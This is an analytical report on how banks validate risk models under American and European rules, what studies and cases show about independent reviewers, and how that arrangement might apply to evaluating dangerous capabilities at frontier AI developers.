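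A bank that decides beforehand how large an error is acceptable will find it harder to excuse a model's poor results later. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that a bank should adjust or rebuild a model if its results consistently fall outside thresholds the bank set in advance. European supervisors check that a bank's validation procedures include fixed targets and tolerances. Both the US and European regulators also want more than one kind of test, because a model can rank borrowers correctly from safest to riskiest and still underestimate how many of them will default.

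Outcomes are less informative when defaults are rare. If a bank's model gives each of 100 large corporate borrowers a 0.2% chance of defaulting in a year, it predicts an 82% chance of no defaults that year. If each borrower's true risk were 1%, the chance of no defaults would still be 37%. One year without defaults therefore can't establish that the model is right. The Federal Reserve and OCC acknowledged that banks sometimes lack the data to compare predictions with outcomes, and said that senior managers should then be told about the model's limitations before relying on it.

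Internal auditors check the overall system. They look at whether validation happened on time, whether the bank enforces its limits on models, and whether the validators have the right incentives to find and report problems. They do not repeat the validators' calculations. Auditors who have helped validate a model should stay out of the audit of the overall system. Under the American guidance, the auditors report their findings on models to the board or its delegate.

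### What the 2011 guidance asked of American banks

SR 11-7's central idea is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve and OCC defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. They wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

The agencies thought validators have better incentives when they are further removed from the model's development, the bank pays them suitably, and its culture welcomes criticism. The guidance suggests tying validators' pay and performance reviews directly to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased they are. A validator whose bonus depended on how many models the bank approved would have a reason to examine them less closely.

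Competent validators understand both the mathematics and the business. A good statistician who knew nothing about lending might check every line of the default model without realising that the bank had recently begun lending to riskier firms. Validators should ask for the developer's account, because the developer knows the model well, but the agencies warned against judging the model's quality on that account alone.

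Validators need influence to get a model changed after they find a problem. The agencies wanted them to have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate findings, and to report to someone with enough standing to get problems fixed. As a practical sign of influence, the agencies suggested a history of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or how it used one. This is a better sign than a job title, but a short list of changes is hard to interpret because the validators may be timid or the developers may be good at their jobs.

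The guidance also explains why banks can't rely on a model's users to find its faults. Lending managers know the business and will complain about a model that rejects good customers, but the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them and may even take favourable results as a sign that the model is sound. An AI evaluation team makes the same mistake if it searches for bugs only after an alarming score.

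Validation should generally be done by people who did not develop the model, do not use it and have no stake in whether it passes. The agencies allowed an exception because developers and users may be the best people to do some of the work. For example, whoever built the default model could probably test its sensitivity to debt figures faster than anyone else. An independent person must then review that work critically and carry out further checks.

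SR 11-7 did not require banks to give validators their own chain of managers. It said that separate reporting lines may support independence, but that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", because a bank may have other ways of keeping validators objective. It suggested looking at how thorough and clear the documentation is, what problems objective reviewers have found, and what management did about them.

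A bank could give its validators a separate department and a senior boss and still fall short of this standard if nobody acted on their findings. The standard is harder to apply than a rule about reporting lines, because an outsider can read an organisation chart in a minute but has to go through years of validation reports to learn whether the validators seriously challenged the models. By then the bank may have made many loans using a poor model.

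The guidance was stricter about models in which validators found serious deficiencies. Until the bank fixes the deficiencies, it should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints. If they are too severe to fix, it should reject the model. Risk-control staff could let a bank postpone some validation work, but only temporarily and with safeguards such as deadlines and limits on the model's use. The agencies also expected banks to review each model at least once a year. They noted that validation is especially useful in good times, when estimates of losses can become too optimistic.

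### Three arrangements in Europe

European rules pay more attention to the organisation chart. The ECB lists three ways in which a bank can separate validators from developers:

- They work in two units that report to different senior managers.
- They work in two units that report to the same senior manager.
- They are separate staff within one unit.

For credit models, Article 10 of the European Commission's regulation lists what supervisors must verify. Some conditions apply to every bank. Validators must be independent of the people and managers responsible for making loans or designing the model. They must also be different people from the staff of the credit risk control unit, the department responsible for the bank's credit models. The validation function must report directly to senior management.

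Article 10 then adds conditions that become more numerous as the separation becomes weaker.

| Arrangement | What supervisors must also verify | Which banks can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Two units, different senior managers | Validators have enough resources and qualified staff, and their pay does not depend on credit risk control or lending | Any bank; the ECB expects the most robust arrangement at large and complex banks |
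| Two units, same senior manager | The conditions above, and: senior managers properly consider validators' findings; nobody exerts undue influence on those findings; the bank makes the necessary corrections on time; internal audit regularly checks all of this | The regulation excludes no bank by category, but supervisors assess whether the arrangement suits the bank's size and complexity |
| Separate staff in one unit | All the conditions above, and effective separation between validators and other staff | Only banks that are not systemically important; the ECB considers that it could suit small legal entities |

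A systemically important bank is one whose failure could damage the wider financial system. The regulation bars such banks from putting validators and credit risk control staff in one unit. Article 10 does not automatically bar them from putting two separate units under one senior manager, but the ECB says in its guide that large and complex banks should choose the most robust form of independence. The guide is meant to describe how the ECB understands and applies the law, without going beyond it. A large bank with a shared senior manager would therefore have to persuade its supervisor that the arrangement was adequate.

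The added conditions make sense for a bank whose chief risk officer is in charge of both units. The developers may have promised a new default model by the end of the year, while the validators think it underestimates losses. The chief risk officer would then have to explain any delay to the rest of management and might press the validators to soften their report. Under the regulation, supervisors would have to check that nobody exerted undue influence on the report, that senior managers had a process for considering it, and that the bank made any necessary corrections on time. Internal auditors would have to check the same things regularly, because supervisors are not at the bank every day.

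The pay condition applies to senior managers responsible for validation as well as to their staff. Read literally, it means that the chief risk officer's pay could not depend on the performance of the credit risk control unit, even though the officer also oversees that unit. The ECB adds that the reporting lines of validation and credit risk control may meet only at the senior manager, so a bank would not meet the requirement if its head of model development also supervised a group of validators.

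When a bank keeps model development and validation in one unit, the regulation still requires developers and validators to be different people, and the ECB expects them to work in separate sub-teams with different tasks. Two colleagues therefore cannot take turns building and checking each other's models, even at a small bank where few people understand the mathematics. The rule presumably exists because colleagues who swap roles would each have a reason to be lenient.

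These conditions largely overlap with the American idea of effective challenge. The rule on pay concerns incentives, the rule on qualified staff concerns competence, and the rules on findings and corrections concern influence. But the European rules start with structure, and they require more proof of good conduct when validation is less separate from development. Under another article, supervisors also assess how every bank, including those with fully separate units, reports and deals with validators' findings.

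The European Commission's regulation also specifies how supervisors must check what banks do in practice. They must read internal policies and the minutes of relevant committees, and interview staff and senior managers or obtain written statements from them. For validation, they must examine each person's role, the annual work plan, the manuals and the plan for acting on each recommendation. Supervisors could learn from committee minutes, but not from an organisation chart, that the chief risk officer had overruled the validators three times in a year. These powers make the rules easier to enforce, but they don't show whether separation makes models more accurate.

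None of the three arrangements requires validators to report to the board's outside directors, and their reporting line ends with senior management. Internal auditors are in a somewhat similar position. The ECB wants them to report directly to the "management body", but its guide uses that term for the body's executive members. The ECB considers it best practice to send audit findings to the audit committee, the appropriate level of management, or both. This is a weaker separation from management than Schuett had in mind when he proposed internal audit for AI developers.

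The regulation also sets when banks must validate their models. Before a bank uses a new credit model to calculate its capital or manage its risks, validators must review the data and the choice of method and variables, check how the bank has built the model into its computer systems, and test its performance. They must do the same after a material change to the model. Banks must compare every credit model's forecasts with outcomes at least once a year. The ECB generally treats a switch from a traditional model to one based mostly on machine learning as a material change, so the bank must validate the model again as if it were new.

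The three arrangements do not cover every kind of financial risk. The ECB excludes counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a trade will fail to pay, because EU law has separate rules for the units that manage it. Article 10 is about credit models, so for models of market risk, such as the risk of losses from falling share prices, the ECB relies partly on draft technical standards that it describes as best practice.

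### The American revision of 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC did not help write the 2011 guidance but adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks.

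The new guidance is not enforceable in itself, and the agencies promised not to criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or behave in an unsafe or unsound way. For example, a supervisor could not object simply because a bank had no independent review of its model for predicting loan defaults, but could step in if the model's faults had led to reckless lending.

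The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many complex models or do unusual kinds of business. The definition of a model now covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets.

The Federal Reserve still uses the concept of effective challenge, but now describes it as the work of people with appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. It has replaced the word "incentives" with "independence" and dropped both the 2011 suggestions about validators' pay and the general principle that validators should have no stake in whether a model passes.

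The agencies now place less weight on organisational structure than they did in 2011. They wrote that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. The change is partial, since SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, already did not treat separate reporting lines as proof of independence. But SR 11-7 did list them as a possible support for independence, and it gave more detail about what supervisors should look for instead.

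The agencies still gave reporting lines some weight. In a passage on roles and responsibilities, the Federal Reserve cites misaligned incentives between reporting lines, such as those for development and validation, as an example of a conflict of interest. A bank should address such conflicts through clear roles and accountability. It can therefore choose almost any structure, including one that a European supervisor would reject, provided the review is rigorous.

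The new text omits several of the firmer passages in SR 11-7. The 2011 guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year, while the new version lets the timing vary with the model and its use. The agencies dropped the warning that users rarely challenge results that favour them, and now write mainly about the useful insights that users provide. They also no longer state that a bank should bar or tightly restrict a model with significant deficiencies, and now describe validation as a way to clarify a model's appropriate use and whether the bank may need to correct something.

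The new guidance also gives "an urgent business need" as an example of when a bank might use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned and consider controls such as limits on the model's use. SR 11-7 also allowed early use, but its example was a lack of data. The difference matters because the people who want to use a model often decide what is urgent, while a lack of data is a fact about the model. A lending manager with a sales target, for example, could honestly believe that the bank needed a new default model at once.

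These changes give banks more freedom to match their checks to the size of the risk. A bank may gain little, for example, from a full yearly review of a minor model that forecasts office costs. The agencies say the revision is meant to give banks this freedom and reflects fifteen years of supervision and industry comments. But banks that validate important models poorly now have fewer specific expectations to meet.

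The revised guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. The agencies called these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to determine suitable controls through their existing risk management. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so it would apply to a machine-learning model that predicts defaults from a borrower's accounts but not to a chatbot that reads the same accounts and recommends whether to lend. In its April bulletin, the OCC said the agencies planned to request information about how banks use AI.

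The OCC addressed part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection, and includes sections on extending model risk management and on independent challenge. It creates no new requirements for banks, as the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes. The OCC also recognizes that validating a system once may not be enough when its answers vary or an outside supplier can change how it behaves, a point highlighted in the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

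## What banks and audits show about independence and accuracy

Bank rules on validation are based on the assumption that people with no stake in a model judge it more accurately. Researchers have strong evidence that banks tend to report lower risk when a low estimate benefits them. They have much less evidence that independent checkers correct this, because few studies compare organisations with more and less independent checkers. A well-documented failure at JPMorgan Chase shows that a separate review group can approve a bad model.

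### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

Value at risk, or VaR, estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a bad but not extraordinary period. A trading desk with a one-day VaR of $66 million at the 95% level can expect to lose more than $66 million on about one trading day in twenty, but VaR doesn't measure how much more.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. By early 2012 it also held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. In January its trades pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit, a cap on estimated potential losses. The office could have reduced its positions, but it was about to finish a new VaR model that would produce a lower figure. Executives temporarily raised the limit while the office finished the model.

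A mathematician in the office's London branch built the new model. JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that he had never built a VaR model before and did not get the help he asked for. He reported to a trader who believed the old model overstated the risk. The trader may have been sincere, and new banking rules gave the office another reason to replace the model. But a lower VaR would also give the trader's business more room under its limits.

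The office needed approval from the Model Review Group, a separate team at the bank. The reviewers did only limited testing of the model against past trading results. They noticed that staff had to copy and paste data between Excel spreadsheets, and they asked the office to automate the process. They approved the model at the end of January without making sure that the office could automate it in time, and nobody followed up. Staff in the investment office had been pressing for a quick decision. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried because of this pressure and that it might have made them more willing to overlook the problems.

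The office's VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, according to a US Senate subcommittee's report of March 2013. When losses grew in the spring of 2012, the bank went back to the old model and then discovered a mistake in the new one. A spreadsheet calculated the change in a rate by dividing the difference between the new and old rates by their sum, when the mathematician had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the intended formula would give a change of about 9.5%, while the spreadsheet gave about 4.8%. The mistake made the markets look about half as volatile as they were, which lowered VaR.

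On 10 May 2012 JPMorgan disclosed that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of April, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. In its quarterly report filed that day, the bank stated that its own management had evaluated its disclosure controls and found them effective. The Senate subcommittee put the eventual loss at $6.2 billion or more.

American regulators had told banks a year earlier that validators need the right incentives, competence and influence. At JPMorgan, the incentive problem was clearest on the development side, because the mathematician who built the model worked for a trader who wanted a lower figure. The reviewers did not work for that trader, but they still felt the trading office's impatience. Competence was also lacking, since the mathematician was new to this kind of work and the reviewers missed an error they would have caught by recalculating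 a few rates by hand.

The reviewers' influence was probably the weakest of the three. They found a serious problem and could have withheld approval until the office fixed it, but they accepted a promise to fix it. Being separate from the developers gave them a chance to object, but it did not ensure that an objection would delay anything.

A sound VaR model might not have prevented the losses. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly tolerated them. One disaster also cannot establish how often review groups fail. When a review group stops a bad model, there is usually no loss to investigate, so the public record overrepresents failures.

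### Whether banks underestimate risk when it pays

Economists have used the capital rules to look for bias in risk estimates across many banks. Under the model-based rules, the capital a bank must hold against a loan depends on its own estimates of the borrower's chance of default, the amount the borrower would owe at default, and the share of the loan the bank would lose (Plosser and Santos, 2018, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*). Low estimates help a bank most when it is already short of capital, so if incentives affect the estimates, such banks should report the lowest risk.

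A bank with low risk estimates may simply lend to safer companies. Plosser and Santos avoided this problem by studying syndicated loans, in which several banks each supply part of the money to the same borrower. Every bank has to estimate the risk of the same company, and those with less capital reported lower risk. An earlier version of the paper found that the difference in default probability could reach 1 percentage point across a bank's portfolio, enough to reduce a forecast of 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers to 100.

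The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for permanent differences between banks, so it can't be only that banks short of capital are always worse at modelling. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate tends to save more capital or is harder for an outsider to dispute. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on the loans less well, which suggests they contained less information about the borrowers.

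Plosser and Santos compared banks with one another, so their main result does not establish whose estimates were right. A bank with plenty of capital might have been too pessimistic. Checking this requires data on which borrowers later defaulted. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses such data from Germany. From 2007, German banks could calculate their capital requirements either with their own risk models or with a traditional method that did not rely on them. Banks adopted their own models in stages, so the researchers could compare loans made under the two methods.

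In a working-paper version, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. A bank that expected 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers would have seen 250 to 300. The financial crisis began soon after the reform, so even honest forecasts made beforehand would probably have been too low. But the crisis also affected loans under the traditional method, and Behn and colleagues found that those loans had lower default and loss rates than loans made under the model-based approach.

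They also found that banks charged higher interest on the loans made under their own models, which suggests that the lenders knew these loans were riskier. This is some of the best evidence against honest error, because an honest mistake about risk should have affected a loan's interest rate as well as the capital held against it. Banks whose capital requirements would fall the most if they reported low estimates also underreported risk more.

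The data still don't show who inside the banks was responsible. A developer might have chosen favourable data, a manager might have rejected a cautious version, or the bank might have shifted its lending towards borrowers whose risk the model happened to underestimate. In the last case, nobody would have needed to alter an estimate. Whatever the cause, neither the banks' own checks nor the supervisors who approved the models stopped the bias.

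Researchers can compare estimates with outcomes more quickly for value-at-risk (VaR) models, because banks can check the forecasts every trading day. An exception is a day when a bank loses more than its VaR. At the 99% level used for capital rules, a bank with an accurate model should have an exception on about one trading day in a hundred, or 0.6 times a quarter.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their capital fell. Their first draft, from 2014, estimated that a typical fall (one standard deviation) tripled the number of exceptions, though the published abstract does not repeat that figure. The effect was stronger at banks with larger trading operations and when the whole financial system was at risk.

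The average number of exceptions is a poor guide to underreporting, as the figures in the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) illustrate:

| Period | Average exceptions per bank each quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.08 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.64 |
| 2010–2012 | 0.18 |
| Expected from an accurate 99% model | about 0.6 |

Banks had far fewer exceptions than expected before and after the crisis, so they were overstating their risk in those years, at least on average. During the crisis they had more than twice as many as expected. That could have happened to honest banks whose models relied on calm years. Begley and colleagues therefore needed to separate two reasons why a bank's real risk might exceed its reported risk. In a presentation of the research, Begley and colleagues set this out roughly as follows:

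actual risk − reported risk = error in forecasting market movements + understatement due to incentives

They used the bank's capital, measured by its ratio of equity to assets, as a proxy for the incentive. This works only if falling capital is unrelated to how hard markets are to forecast. The two could easily be related, because a bank that loses money in a turbulent quarter ends it with less capital, and the turbulence may continue into the next quarter and cause more exceptions.

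Begley and colleagues dealt with this partly by using a threshold in the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital. A few exceptions in a year don't affect how much capital a bank must hold, but beyond a set number the requirement rises. The expected benefit of underreporting therefore changes abruptly at that number, while there is no reason to expect market turbulence to change there too. They found that banks' behaviour changed as the incentive would predict, which supports a causal link. They concluded that banks' own risk figures are least informative when they matter most.

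A bank can lower its reported value-at-risk with choices that an expert could defend, such as leaving turbulent years out of the price data. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on banks' modelling methods by hand and found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the length of the historical data and the period over which the bank measured losses. Banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods. This is similar to an AI developer reporting the lowest of five defensible test scores, though the banks had to keep using a method that supervisors could inspect.

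These studies all measure what banks reported after any internal review. They are good evidence that review did not eliminate the bias, but the bias might have been larger without review. None compares banks whose validators reported to different people, so they can't show whether a better reporting line would have reduced the bias.

### Whether independent risk staff make a difference

The study of banks that comes closest to testing organisational independence examines whole risk departments rather than model validators. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at the 74 largest publicly listed US bank holding companies. They collected the data by hand, including whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.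 A risk officer whose pay is closer to the chief executive's presumably has more influence.

Companies that scored well in 2006, just before the financial crisis, held fewer private-label mortgage securities, which are bundles of home loans with no government-backed guarantee. They also traded fewer derivatives off their balance sheets, and they were less exposed to large losses in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that companies with higher scores had lower risk across the whole period from 2000 to 2008.

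A cautious board might both pay its risk officer well and avoid risky mortgages, in which case the officer's status would not explain the bank's safety. The researchers tried to rule this out by controlling for fixed differences between companies, which removes the influence of any culture that stayed the same throughout. They also controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance, and for the possibility that past risk had shaped the later risk function. These are serious precautions, but they would not account for a new chief executive who promoted the risk officer and sold the mortgages in the same year.

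Even if strong risk departments did cause the difference, the result concerns how much risk companies took, not how accurately they measured it. A risk officer who distrusted an inaccurate model could keep a bank out of mortgages without making the model any more accurate. The index also combines authority, pay and board oversight, so it can't isolate the effect of independence. Still, the finding fits the JPMorgan case, where the reviewers lacked the standing, or perhaps the courage, to delay a decision.

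Credit rating agencies offer a more direct comparison of accuracy. Companies that issue bonds usually pay an agency to rate them, so the agency risks losing business if its ratings are harsh. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of two teams inside one agency. The ratings team was closer to the business side, while an internal surveillance team monitored the agency's ratings. Both teams judged collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of loans or bonds, and the surveillance team was more accurate. Later downgrades were more likely where the two teams' accuracy differed more.

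This comparison is unusually relevant to an in-house evaluation team because both groups worked for the same agency and judged the same securities. But the agency did not assign analysts to the teams at random. The surveillance team may have had more cautious people, better methods or later information, since its job was to watch securities that the agency had already rated. The comparison therefore suggests, but does not establish, that distance from the business side helped.

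Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared a rating agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. If the agencies had only used different methods, the gap should not have depended on the money involved. But the study is about who pays a whole organisation, and moving a team to a different manager inside a company would not change who ultimately pays it.

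### Random assignment of auditors in Gujarat

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide stronger evidence that a different arrangement can make assessors more accurate. Since 1996, plants that could cause serious pollution had been required to submit a yearly audit by a firm they chose and paid themselves. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons, measured its pollution and sent their report to the plant and the state regulator.

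Gujarat had tried to keep the auditors honest. Each audit team had four members with specified scientific or engineering degrees, and the regulator had to recertify it every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

Even the people involved considered the audits unreliable. Auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. This was often less than the cost of the required measurements, so auditors presumably reported some readings they had not taken. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave most only a cursory review.

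Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned half the plants in each region to a new system and left the others under the old one.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit |
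| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | A technical agency repeated a random 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Pay depended on accuracy from the second year |

The repeat measurements, or back-checks, came from the same places in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the experiment, the same agencies also made unannounced visits to some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty between the two groups.

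Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the pollution standard. Many of these false readings were just below the legal limit, where they would presumably look less suspicious than a very clean result. The new system cut the rate of false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors under the new system also reported readings 50% to 70% higher than those under the old system, after accounting for the back-checks.

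Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Their reports were more accurate when the plant didn't choose or pay them and someone might repeat their measurements, so differences in the auditors' skill or training can't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that their average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants risked the most from an honest report.

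Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than any of the bank studies, but it applies to the package as a whole. Every plant under the new system received the same package, and each part of it could plausibly have improved the reports:

- A plant that could not choose its auditor could not dismiss one for an unwelcome finding.
- The higher fee paid for measurements that auditors might previously have skipped. It also gave them more to lose if the regulator decertified them.
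- An auditor who invented a reading now had a one-in-five chance that someone would measure the same thing again.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more.

Only the first of these is purely about independence. The fee also gave the auditors resources, and the back-checks could have worked even if the plants still chose and paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues say their experiment cannot separate the effects. They offer some non-experimental evidence that the second-year accuracy pay had its own effect, and they cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. If auditing in Gujarat worked similarly, the higher fee might have achieved little without the back-checks.

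Finding out which of the reform's four parts mattered would have required giving different plants different combinations of them. There are 16 possible combinations, so each would have been tested on only about 30 plants. Testing all four parts together was probably the better way to learn whether any reform could work, but it means the trial doesn't prove that changing who appoints an assessor is enough on its own.

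Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. Much of the false reporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, since auditors were selling reports for less than the measurements cost. But an assessor who sincerely prefers a convenient method might go on preferring it even if someone else paid them. Back-checks would be more likely to expose both kinds of error, provided someone can repeat the measurement and trust the result.

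## How far the banking arrangement fits an AI developer

People who write about overseeing frontier AI developers often borrow from finance, but rarely from bank model validation. Most draw on broader practices, such as how banks organise all their risk work or how accountants check a company's books. The case for using model validation as a template is therefore mostly implicit, and it depends on which part of an AI developer's work corresponds to the bank's model.

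### Who has proposed it

Schuett built his 2022 proposal on the three lines model, which has roots in banking. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, suggested something similar in 1999, and regulators began recommending the model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of financial institutions had adopted it. But the three lines model covers every kind of risk a company takes, and a bank could adopt it without having anyone recheck the formula it uses to predict defaults. Schuett's later proposal concerns internal auditors, who in a bank check that validation happened but don't repeat it.

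Brundage and colleagues looked for lessons in food and product testing, aviation, penetration testing (hiring experts to break into a computer system) and financial auditing. Financial auditing is the closest of these to model validation, but in an audit, outside accountants check a company's published accounts. Other writers borrow from government oversight of finance. A writer in Lawfare suggested giving AI companies' safety teams some of the Federal Reserve's independence from the president. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes an industry body whose board includes company representatives and independent directors.

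The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to the bank guidance in the playbook for its AI risk framework. According to a copy on myctrl.tools, the playbook suggests "effective challenge", the bank regulators' phrase, to organisations too small for three lines of defence. It also calls for regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system (myctrl.tools, *MEASURE-1.3*), which is close to what American regulators asked of banks in 2011. However, NIST wrote the advice for organisations in general, and it presents effective challenge more as a matter of culture than of structure. According to NIST's *Govern* page, the agency is also revising the framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards.

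*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) is about frontier developers, but it cites SR 11-7 and its 2026 replacement only as related work. Its proposal resembles an oral exam, in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) follows SR 11-7 much more closely, down to the tests validators should run, but it is about banks that use generative AI, not the companies that develop it.

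### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument for copying banks would run like this:

1. People who build a model, or earn money from it, gain when the company approves it.
2. That stake biases their judgment of the model.
3. Reviewers without the stake are less biased, so their results are more accurate.
4. All of this is as true of AI developers as it is of banks.

If the premises hold, an AI developer should have its models judged by people who neither built them nor gain from their release.

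A model's builders gain from its approval, but so do others. In a bank, the lending staff who use a model of default risk may gain more from a low estimate than the statisticians who built it. At an AI developer, an evaluator who owns company shares gains from a successful launch, whoever they report to. Moving evaluators out of the training team frees them from that team's deadlines and its pride in the model, but they still have an interest in the company's success.

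The evidence that a financial stake biases judgment is strong for banks. Banks short of capital reported lower risk than other banks did for the same borrowers. For AI developers, the evidence is mainly employees' accounts of pressure and haste, and nobody has measured how much a financial stake changes a danger score.

The premise about separate reviewers is the weakest. None of the bank studies compares validators who report to different bosses, and the reform in Gujarat changed not only who chose the auditors but also how they were paid, and it checked their work. Schuett found some evidence on internal audit, including a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany in which managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Those perceptions don't show that any estimate became more accurate.

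Boeing's experience suggests that employees with an independent role on paper can still worry about what their employer will do, so a separate title may not be enough. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the US aviation regulator when they checked the company's aircraft. In internal surveys, 39% of them perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Brundage and colleagues describe these surveys in connection with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The surveys measured pressure and fear, so they don't establish that any particular check was wrong.

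Even if separate reviewers are less biased, they may be less accurate, because they know the system less well. Suppose an AI model would score 55% on a hacking test with the best possible elicitation, and the threshold is 50%. The people who built the model know it well, so their results vary little, with a standard deviation of 3 points, but their stake lowers the score by 6 points on average. A separate team's results are only 1 point too low on average but have a standard deviation of 7 points. The typical size of an error combines the two:

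typical error = √(bias² + standard deviation²)

This gives an overall error of 6.7 points for the builders and 7.1 for the separate team, so the builders are slightly more accurate. But if errors follow a bell curve, the builders will report a score below the threshold 63% of the time, and the separate team 28%. A company that cares most about not missing a dangerous model should prefer the separate team.

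The example overstates the benefit of separation. Testers unfamiliar with the model are unlikely to err equally in both directions, because weak elicitation lowers scores. If inexperience lowered the separate team's average by another 5 points, to 49%, the team would miss the danger about 56% of the time, almost as often as the builders. Separation therefore helps only if the separate team is good at elicitation and has enough time with the model. Inexperience is less of a problem in banking, where an inexperienced validator has no particular tendency to make loans look safe.

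### Two ways to draw the comparison

The obvious comparison treats the AI model as the thing to validate, so the training team corresponds to the bank's model developers and the evaluation team to its validators. Under this version, a company would need a full evaluation team that has its own elicitation experts and includes nobody who trained the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frontier developers already meet that minimum.

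A bank's loan-default model produces an estimate, which the validators check. An AI model doesn't estimate its own danger, so the evaluation team has to make the first estimate, and this arrangement leaves that estimate unchecked.

Evaluators also can't do much of what bank validators do before a model goes into use. In the simple loan formula described earlier, a validator can see that each missed payment adds 0.7 to a borrower's score and ask whether that is sensible. Bodkin and colleagues quote Judge, Nitzberg and Russell's observation that an AI system's behaviour is not yet "legible" from its code and parameters. Evaluators therefore have to learn about the model mainly by testing it.

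The other comparison treats the evaluation itself as the model. Some dangerous-capability evaluations come close to the Federal Reserve's definition of a model, because they use statistics to turn data into an estimate. The Frontier Model Forum describes combining trial results with the number of potential attackers, their likelihood of pursuing harmful goals and their chance of success in real conditions.

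Suppose 12 of 60 novices complete a safe stand-in for part of an attack with the AI model's help, and 6 of 60 complete it without. The model has raised the success rate by 10 percentage points. The evaluators assume that ten people a year would attempt the real attack, and that one in ten of those who could pass the trial would also succeed in reality. The expected number of extra attacks is then:

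10 attempts × 0.10 extra success × 0.10 carried over to reality = 0.1 a year

That is one extra attack every ten years. A reviewer would notice that nothing in the trial supports the one-in-ten assumption. If the true figure were one in a hundred, the estimate would fall to one extra attack a century. The reviewer would also notice that the trial was small. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in success runs from about −3 to +23 percentage points, so the result is consistent with no help and with more than twice the help reported.

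Under this comparison the evaluators are the developers, and someone else has to validate their work. The two versions lead to different staffing:

| | AI model as the bank's model | Evaluation as the bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Training team | Evaluation team |
| Validators | Evaluation team | Reviewers who did not design the tests |
| Main question | Can the AI model do something dangerous? | Do the tests justify the conclusion about danger? |
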